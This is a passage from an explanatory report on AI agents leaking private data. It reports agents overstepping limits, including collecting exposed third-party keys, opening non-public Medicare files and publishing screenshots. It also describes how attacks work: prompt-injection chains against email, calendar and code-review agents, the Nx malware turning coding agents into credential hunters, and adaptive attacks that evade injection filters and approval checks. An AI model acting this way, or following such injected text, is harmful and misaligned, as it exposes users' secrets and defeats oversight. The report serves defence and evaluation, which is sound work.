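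Other benchmarks focus on personal data. Many researchers use an idea called contextual integrity to decide whether a disclosure is wrong. Lahjouji and Colaco explain that whether sharing is acceptable then depends on the setting, the sender, the recipient, and the norms that apply. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression, but telling the patient's employer is a leak.

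Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called PrivacyLens. They started from 493 privacy norms and expanded each into a short story and a record of an agent's work that stops just before the last step, such as writing an email or a post. By then the agent has read both the information it needs and something it shouldn't pass on. The benchmark tests whether the final message reveals the sensitive part. GPT-4 leaked it in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy.

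The models did much better when the researchers asked them whether sharing such information would be acceptable. So a model can correctly answer that sharing something is unacceptable and still share it while carrying out a task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are probably too high for current ones.

*AgentDAM* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, tests whether agents on simulated websites use personal data only when a task needs it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude often used sensitive details unnecessarily. This standard is stricter than checking whether the recipient may see the data, because an agent can fail by typing a customer's phone number into a form that didn't require it.

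Each of these tests covers only part of what an agent does. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, files, memory and messages to other agents under a single privacy policy. An agent could pass a test of its emails while copying a patient's details into its notes. They also note that agents become less useful as they withhold more. A leak rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work the agent completed.

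### Leaks from agents in use

*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, September 9, 2026) describes traces that independent researchers found of agents apparently built by OpenAI. Vanderbilt University publicly posts statistics on visits to its website. The agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and these requests put their queries for FBI crime data into a log that anyone could read. The log also contained one user's access key.

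The key was probably for the same crime statistics service, which publishes its data anyway, so the damage may have been small. But the agents could have exposed a more valuable key in the same way. The researchers also found that agents had exploited other people's leaks by collecting keys left exposed online and using them to get crime data.

According to Nolan, the agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some of them about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In a related test described in OpenAI's system card for Astra, agents find a simulated message board with posts that encourage them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour,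 so 52% is not the rate to expect in normal use.

In some incidents the agent obtains data instead of sending it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. OpenAI disclosed the incident in September. If the company had no right to see the files, this was a leak whether or not the agent passed anything on. The files may not have included anyone's diagnosis, because Medicare also keeps files about payments and contractors.

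In the NordLayer case that TechRadar reported on November 22, 2026, the coding assistant made the same mistake in session after session. TechRadar attributes such repetition to agents' lack of institutional memory, which leads them to ignore past warnings. An employee would probably remember being reprimanded for the mistake, but an agent that starts each session afresh can repeat it.

### Have real attackers stolen data through agents?

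Most of the thefts that researchers describe are demonstrations. For example, Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. But attackers have used victims' own agents to look for secrets.

In August 2025 somebody published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When a developer installed one, the malware looked for coding agents on the computer, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini tool, and told them to search for files that might contain credentials or cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded stolen data to public projects in the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct credentials. The package registry removed the malicious versions within hours, but by then anyone browsing GitHub could have copied the secrets.

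In the Nx theft, unlike in the prompt injections that AgentDojo simulates, the malware was already running on the developer's computer and could have searched the files itself. Using agents made the search more flexible because the attacker could describe what to look for in ordinary language. A model that ignored the instructions on every malicious web page would not have prevented the malware from being installed, although it might have refused to help with the search.

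Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents through indirect injection. This is evidence of intent, and it makes the shortage of confirmed thefts less reassuring because the tools may be new.

### What would it take to know the real leak rate?

Calculating a leak rate requires both the number of leaks and the number of tasks or messages in which a leak could have happened. Incident reports give only the number of leaks, and in different units. Glow counted images, OpenAI counted instances of its agents posting them, and NordLayer counted sessions. Without knowing how many screenshots agents handled safely, nobody can tell whether Glow's 13,000 images were one in ten or one in a million.

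Attack tests supply a different part of the calculation. The expected number of thefts is roughly

number of tasks × share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack × chance that the attack succeeds

The tests estimate only how often attacks succeed. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month, one in 1,000 of those tasks involves a malicious message, and 0.2% of attacks succeed. The company should expect one successful attack about every five months. If one in 100 tasks involves a malicious message, it should expect two a month with the same model. Both rates of malicious messages are invented, and a real company may have little idea which is closer to its own.

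Many leaks also leave nothing for the user to notice. In *Silent Egress*, 95% of the successful attacks ended with a harmless-looking answer. Outside researchers found the key in Vanderbilt's log, and the manufacturer in Glow's report learned about its screenshots from an outside company. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how many people are looking. A rise in reports might mean that agents leak more often, that more people use them or that researchers have become better at finding leaks.

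Commercial interests affect the figures in both directions, because developers benefit from low attack rates and companies that sell security products benefit from high ones. Even an honest vendor can influence a result by choosing the tasks, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment evaluations and says that seeing no failures doesn't prove a model will be reliable elsewhere.

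An organisation can detect some leaks by giving its agents decoy credentials, like the keys researchers leaked on GitHub. If somebody uses a decoy, the organisation knows it leaked. But decoys won't detect an agent mentioning a colleague's illness to the wrong team. To estimate how often that happens, somebody has to read a sample of the agent's messages and know who was entitled to see what.

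## Which designs keep secrets from leaving, and what do they cost?

Keeping the SSH key where the reviewing agent can't reach it protects it without relying on the model's judgement. Other designs let the agent work with private data but restrict where the data can go. Filters rely on judgement the most, because a model has to recognise each attack.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the agent's passwords and keys. The agent sends the broker a request without a key, for example to list the open issues in a GitHub project. The broker checks the request, adds the key, forwards the request to GitHub and returns the response.

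Many developers still keep keys where the agent can read them. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in startup scripts and in settings files that every user of the machine could open. The design moves all these credentials to a broker that runs beside each agent.

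Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. A program in the sandbox got a logged-in response from GitHub without supplying a key. The researchers then searched for the key in the program's environment variables, in its outgoing requests and in 12 places where computers often store credentials. They also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the broker had attached the key to those requests too. All 16 checks had the expected result.

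A connection to an economic data service failed, though, because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. The key didn't leak, but the agent couldn't get the data. One drawback of this design is that someone has to configure each service correctly.

The vendor's sixteen checks show how the product is supposed to work, but not that it is secure. Kenney and colleagues didn't test what happens when an attacker controls a service the broker trusts. That service would receive the real key and might be able to send it back to the agent in a response.

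A hijacked agent can also misuse a key without seeing it. Suppose the agent follows an instruction in the stranger's comment to copy a private project into a public one. If the broker allows any request to GitHub, it adds the developer's token and GitHub publishes the code. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats, each out of 25, before and after adding the broker. The scores, which are their own judgements rather than measurements, fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, but only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions.

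Narrow credentials limit this misuse. An agent can't publish anything with a token that can only read one project. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. The attacker who found leaked AWS keys within five minutes could still have used a token that expired after an hour, but the token would not work years later, whereas most of the old keys in GitGuardian's sample still did. Expiry doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the broker, which may keep supplying new tokens.

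*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that gives the agent permission for specific actions. Each web request must fit a set format, and the broker carries out SSH actions itself. The developer could permit the agent to run the tests on one server and nothing else. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it, but these aren't yet evidence that it stops attacks.

A broker protects only credentials. An assistant that summarises medical records has to read them, so the records need some other protection.

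### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode lets ChatGPT access private data but blocks many of the ways that data could leak. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first version, released to organisations in February. With the setting on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. If a malicious instruction makes it request an attacker's web address that contains a password, the request never leaves the network OpenAI controls.

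OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what users give up in this mode. Deep Research and agent mode are off. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't download files for analysis or let code written in its Canvas editor use the network. Search results may be old or missing. Users can still upload files and generate images. A lawyer could have ChatGPT summarise an uploaded contract, but couldn't rely on it to check that morning's news about the other party.

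The largest gap is connected apps. In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn them all off, and administrators choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they are confident that an attacker can't see the result. The Gemini attack used write access to leak the user's meetings to an outsider through a new calendar entry.

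Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a user with a personal account can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't get out, and neither of its descriptions of the setting reports a test. The argument for it is that its mechanism works without the model having to recognise an attack.

OpenAI intended the setting for people such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users. Willison welcomed it but took its existence to mean that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

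### Separating the reader from the private data

An email assistant that couldn't send anything would be of limited use, so another approach is to keep the model that reads strangers' text away from the private data and the tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the rule that untrusted text a model has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

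| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
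| Map-reduce | A separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
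| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal, such as a database search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might open a malicious file, follow the instructions in it and send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The malicious file can still end up on the list of invoices, but its instructions can't make the agent open anything else.

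Fixing the plan in advance is weaker protection. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The assistant chooses the recipient before it reads the calendar, so a malicious calendar entry can't change who gets the email, but it can change the text. The text might include an external image that leaks the schedule when the boss opens the email, as in the attack on Copilot Cowork, so the software also has to remove external images.

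In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the privileged model can use the quarantined model's results without reading them. It refers to each result by a name, such as "address 1", and ordinary software fills in the actual value when it runs the tool. For the pull request, a quarantined model could read the stranger's change and write the review. It would have no shell to run the command in the comment and no private data to put in the review. The stranger's tests would still have to run in a sandbox.

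These patterns make agents less flexible, because developers have to decide in advance what each part may do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both it and its defences rely on current language models. They support the patterns with ten case studies, including a booking assistant and a program that screens job applications.

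### CaMeL's handling of one email

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, with Google DeepMind, 2025) combines a program written in advance with labels on the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism and tests how well it works when agents call other agents.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget to Dana at the address in her latest email. Dana's email includes a message she forwarded from a stranger. That message contains hidden instructions to send the budget to the stranger and to forward the whole inbox too.

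1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches Dana's latest email, has a quarantined model find the address, fetches the budget and sends it to that address.
2. The surrounding software runs the program and keeps the email in a variable that the planning model never reads. The stranger's text therefore can't add a step that forwards the inbox.
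3. The quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools, but the hidden instructions may make it return the stranger's address instead of Dana's.
4. The software labels each value with its origin and with who may read it, and anything derived from a value inherits its label. The address comes from an untrusted email. Only the user and Dana may read the budget.
5. Before sending the email, the software checks the labels against a policy. If the policy requires every recipient to be on the budget's list of readers, the software blocks the email to the stranger.

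Without the policy check, the program would have followed its plan and still sent the budget to the stranger. The check can also block legitimate work. If Dana has a new address, it won't be on the list either, so the user has to step in.

CaMeL resisted AgentDojo's attacks substantially better than defences such as marking untrusted text, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. In their own test, they extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and used five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policy checks, so the improvement came from separating planning from reading. But most attacks failed even without CaMeL, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov,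 also helped write the original CaMeL paper.

The remaining 0.2% matters because CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, where an attacker had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

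Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The fix, called multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so that the receiving planner never reads the data. No attacks in the benchmark succeeded against it. The agents completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model can't revise its plan based on a tool's results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. FIDES hides a result from the planning model only if reading it would put a stricter label on everything the model does next. The model can still read hidden data, but the software may then block some of its later actions.

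The rules for combining labels are simple. If a summary draws on any untrusted text, the summary is untrusted. Its permitted readers are the people who may read every source. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, then the readers of a summary of both are

{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

Before each tool call, the software can apply two policies. The first allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the choice of that action. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read it.

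FIDES can also restrict what a quarantined model outputs. Suppose the user wants to add a meeting to the calendar if a recent email requests one. The quarantined model reads the emails and outputs only yes or no. A malicious email can make that output wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain new instructions for the planning model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers hijacked an ordinary agent 152 times. Without its policy checks, FIDES let 21 attacks succeed, about as many as a simpler defence that removes unneeded tools at the start of the task. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded. AgentDojo counted three, but the researchers inspected them and found that they weren't real successes.

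The labels in this test were better than a company could expect to have. Costa and colleagues knew which fields the AgentDojo attacks used and labelled those fields untrusted. A company has to label its data without that knowledge, and one field wrongly labelled as trusted could let an attack through.

The checks also prevented a lot of legitimate work. This table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

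| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack workspace | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On an equally weighted average of the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent completed 84%. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES did 8 percentage points better than an ordinary agent with the same checks. That comparison is fair for a bank that has already decided to enforce the policies, but for anyone still deciding, it leaves out the 34-point drop from the unprotected agent.

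Some of the failures were intended, because many of the bank tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Others happened when GPT-4o confused the names of variables or called tools it didn't need. A better model helps with these errors. OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's score in the travel setting from 41% to 68%, and newer models may do better.

### A successor that plans around the rules

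In 2026 some of the same researchers published PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that designs like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% compared with an unprotected agent. They argue that this comparison is unfair, because in real use an unprotected agent would keep stopping to ask for approval. An agent with labels has to ask only when it can't establish that an action follows the policy.

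FIDES doesn't give its planning model the policies, so the model may read an untrusted email early and then be unable to do the rest of its task. PRUDENTIA gives the model the labels and policies, and requires it to justify reading hidden data. It can also prompt the user to declare an email trustworthy. If the email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of approving ten actions. But a user who wrongly trusts a malicious email removes the protection for everything the agent does because of it.

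Without human help, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES on AgentDojo, and it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, it needed no approvals. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only in tasks the agent completed, and assumed the user would always say yes.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes a different restriction by letting the model that reads untrusted text also use tools. Its system then relies on the labels to block dangerous calls.

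### What can labels miss?

Labels track data the agent copies or summarises, but not information that leaks through its choices, such as which of two public pages it opens. Neither request contains private data, so the policy permits both. FIDES doesn't prevent this, and its guarantee also excludes timing and the size of network messages. CaMeL has a similar gap, since untrusted data can select between steps already in the program.

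Costa and colleagues consider such leaks limited, but a program that repeats such choices can leak data efficiently, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow. Preventing these leaks would mean that once an agent had read anything secret, it could hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

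Labels can restrict who may read a screenshot even when nobody is attacking, but whether they prevent careless leaks depends on how the owner combines the policies. PRUDENTIA permits an agent to send data if either the recipients may read it or no untrusted text influenced the decision. In Glow's lab test, the agent published screenshots without having read anything malicious, so this policy would probably have allowed it. Costa and colleagues note that a disclosure made without untrusted influence can be assumed to be intentional, but that assumption fails when an agent misunderstands its task. Requiring both conditions would have blocked the upload if somebody had labelled the screenshots as internal, but it would also block more legitimate messages.

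### Filters against attackers who adapt

Filters, or guardrails, are attractive because companies can add them with little effort and without redesigning their agents. However, the protection depends entirely on how accurately the filter detects leaks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, including four filters, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Against the filters, they mainly used a program that tried out malicious texts, received the filter's suspicion score for each, and had a language model rewrite the most promising ones. More than 90% of attacks got past Protect AI's filter, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% got past PIGuard.

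Many successful attack texts looked like ordinary office business. One presented the attacker's goal as a company rule about changing calendar entries. A filter strict enough to block that text would also block real company rules, and the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

Other methods that rely on the model did no better. Marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after it, had reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but attacks adapted to these defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapted attacks also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, from 2% to 96%.

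A stranger who emails a company doesn't see the filter's suspicion score and probably has less computing power than these researchers. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, and even with only limited feedback, the participants between them succeeded in every scenario. The researchers still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

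Results since then are better but don't settle the question. Every attack failed in a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned. Willison still resolved afterwards to look harder for ways to run agents without access to anything harmful, because models have become so good at getting through firewalls when they treat an instruction as genuine.

Researchers have done less of this testing on designs that work outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports one such test of Progent, a defence that checks an agent's actions against policies. The attack succeeded 4.2% of the time before it adapted and 2.6% afterwards. This contrasts sharply with the results for filters, but the paper describes its results as preliminary, with a sample size of three, and leaves CaMeL for future work.

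### How do the designs compare?

| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Cost in tasks or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | The agent can't reveal a key it never receives, if the broker and the services it contacts keep the key secret | Misuse of the access; documents and personal data | Setting up each service, and narrowing and renewing its credentials |
| Lockdown Mode | Web browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network | Connected apps, Codex and wrong answers | No Deep Research or agent mode, and old or missing search results |
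| Separation patterns | Untrusted text can't choose new actions | False results and altered message contents | A separate design for each job, and less flexible agents |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps, and data goes only where the policy permits | Leaks through timing and choices; requests passed between agents, unless they use multi-CaMeL | Writing policies and labels; up to 30% of task completion, by Kolluri and colleagues' estimate for such designs |
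| FIDES and PRUDENTIA | Every tool call follows the policy or stops, if the labels are right | Leaks through timing and choices; wrong labels; careless leaks under some policies | FIDES completed 50% of tasks with GPT-4o, against 84% without protection; PRUDENTIA did up to 9% better than FIDES |
| Filters | Nothing | Attacks adapted to the filter, which succeeded 71% to over 90% of the time in 2025 | Little effort, but false alarms |

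## Can sandboxes and rollback replace approval in advance if leaks cannot be rolled back?

A developer using a coding agent may have to answer hundreds of approval prompts a day. The alternative is to let the agent work without asking, inside a sandbox that limits what it can reach, and restore a checkpoint if something goes wrong. The case for this is strong, because people approve almost everything and can undo most of what agents do.

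Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when a question engages them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

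Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers mentioned limits, visibility or the ability to reverse actions in more than half of their answers. Sandboxes and checkpoints provide some of these.

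Most actions also seem to need no approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents of the company's customers and judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The risk is higher over a whole task, because an agent that makes 100 calls would make 0.8 irreversible ones on average. Claude also classified each call in isolation, so a web request that looked harmless might have come just after the agent read a password.

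The same research found that experienced users let Claude Code run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Interrupting works well when an agent is spending a long time rewriting the wrong part of a program, but an email is sent too quickly for anyone to stop it.

### Four defences against the stranger's pull request

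Witchel's slides for UT Austin compare how four defences would handle the command that uploads the developer's SSH key. The last column of this table adds what each defence would still miss.

| Defence | Effect on this attack | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | None, because restoring files doesn't recall the key | Every other leak |
| Permission prompt | The developer sees the command and can refuse it, if they read it | Commands they approve out of habit, and effects the prompt doesn't show |
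| File sandbox | The agent can't open the key, which is outside the project | Secrets inside the project |
| Network sandbox | The upload fails, because the address isn't on the allowlist | Data that leaves through a permitted destination |

Either sandbox could replace the approval prompt here, even with the developer away, but the checkpoint couldn't because it can't undo a leak. When people propose replacing approval with sandboxes and rollback, the sandbox therefore has to provide all the protection against leaks.

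Whether a sandbox can replace approval in advance depends on the task. An exercise in the slides puts a deploy credential, which lets software publish a new version of a product, in the same repository as the code under review. A file sandbox that lets the agent read the project would also let it read the credential. Microsoft (2026) describes the same problem in automated review, where an agent reads a stranger's text while it has access to secrets. If the agent posts its own review on GitHub, the network sandbox must also allow it to post there.

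### How can restoring a checkpoint mislead?

A restored agent may repeat a leak because it has no record of the first one. A developer who looks only at the restored session won't see any sign of the first leak either.

To avoid acting on the same request twice, services often give each request a reference number and ignore repeats of that number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* that this fails for agents because, while an ordinary program would send an identical request after a restore, a language model writes a new one, which may have a new number.

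Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. A user asks the agent to pay Bob $500. Bob controls another service that the agent contacts after the payment, and he uses it to crash the agent. The restored agent then pays him again under a different reference number. The second payment happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten trials of one model can't establish how often this happens in practice, but they also found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. Users of one framework, CrewAI, reported that it resent emails.

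Sending the same document to the same wrong person twice may do little extra harm. But the restored agent could instead choose a different recipient or attach a different file, which would be a new leak.

Rolling back an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. In another test, an agent used a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. The researchers restored the agent to the moment after the manager had approved, then told it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, and both failed when it kept a list of used approvals. An approval to send one file could presumably be reused to send another in the same way.

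ACRFence would keep a log of irreversible calls that the restore doesn't erase. When a restored agent makes such a call, a second language model compares it with the log:

- If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without sending anything.
- If it differs, for example in its recipient, ACRFence blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
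- If it reuses a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence when they published the design, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. An owner could also use the log to see what has already left, which a restored machine can't show. But the log can't retrieve the first message, and it would miss a leak through a web request that nobody had classed as irreversible.

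*Resume Means Resume* (2026) continues this work by testing how five frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint, and it provides a repair. But only 27 of the 435 works covered in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) include any rollback mechanism.

### Do people notice a dangerous prompt?

Having a person approve actions beforehand can prevent leaks that rollback can't repair, but only if that person refuses the dangerous ones. Anthropic tested how often people do so by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

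Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) blocked 937, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of these. They caught only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so 110 commands, about one in ten of the total, got past both.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own passwords. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, the commands were meant to be obvious, and people who miss six out of seven of them are unlikely to spot a subtle leak reliably.

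An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### How good is automated approval?

By November 12, 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The configuration for American health data still starts with manual approval.

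Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode, in which a classifier checked riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Edits inside the project skipped this check because the user could review them through version control. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

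In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This is a serious weakness in preventing leaks, because a user who asks an agent to "share the results with the team" hasn't said which results or who counts as the team.

Anthropic has since added rules about where confidential data may go, and the classifier now checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outsider. In one incident at the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, so such a check might also have stopped some of the screenshot leaks that Glow found.

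OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have introduced similar systems. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one for OpenAI's Codex, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI says sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. This is close to the 97% that Claude Code users approve, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful.

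Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. These figures measure convenience and don't show how many leaks the reviewer missed.

### What can't an approver see?

Even an attentive person can approve a leak if the approval prompt leaves out important facts. Prompts usually show the command, but its effects may depend on something they don't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Whoever approves the command also approves everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't display. The paper examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without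 asking.

An automated reviewer can have the same difficulty, although Cursor's can open the script before deciding. The version of Anthropic's classifier described above receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the files the agent has read. This prevents malicious text in a file from influencing the classifier, but presumably also prevents it from inspecting a stranger's tests when the agent asks to run them.

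**Encoded content** is hard to review because a person can't tell whether a long string of letters and digits is an image or a compressed list of customers, even if the approval prompt shows every character. Software can decode common formats before the review, but an attacker can use an unusual format or encrypt the data.

The real recipient may not appear either. In PromptArmor's test of Claude Cowork, only the attached key showed that the upload was going to an attacker's account. Even without an attacker, a mailing list that looks like one address may have 400 readers, some of whom have left the company. An agent might also upload code to a project that was private last week but is now public.

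The approver may also see only one step at a time. Reading a settings file is normal, and so is posting a test result, but together they can publish a password. The approver won't notice this unless the system tracks where the data came from. Waghmare and Sufi's session rule does this in a simple way, and information flow control does it more precisely.

### Novee's attack on code-review agents

Elad Meged of the security company Novee exploited this weakness in agents that review code. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the attack, which he tested on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories in their default configurations. The description of a pull request contains an ordinary-looking bug report. The agent takes shell commands from the report, gets them approved and posts their output as a comment.

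The surrounding software approved the commands because they looked safe, and it published the output because that was the default. Neither decision was unreasonable alone, but together they made Anthropic's agent disclose secrets. No person was checking each step, and a reviewer who saw only a request to run a read command probably wouldn't have helped much.

Meged reported several findings to Anthropic, which paid him for them and patched the specific flaws. He says each patch showed him where to look next. By the final round, he could recover secrets without the agent connecting to an attacker's server, writing anything or leaving a log. Google published an advisory with a severity score of 10 out of 10 because its software had not enforced a restriction the operator had set. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a workflow could leave something behind that the next stage trusted.

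Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that an attacker could use the flaws to steal credentials by filing a single GitHub issue. Novee sells AI agents that test companies' security, so it benefits when such findings get attention. But the vendors' payments and the advisory are good evidence that the flaws were real.

Meged recommends checking again when something uses the output. A command that only reads a file may be harmless while the result stays in the sandbox, but publishing that result is a separate decision. A reviewer who saw the finished comment, with a password in it, would be much more likely to notice the leak than one who saw only the command.

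### Holding outgoing items at the boundary

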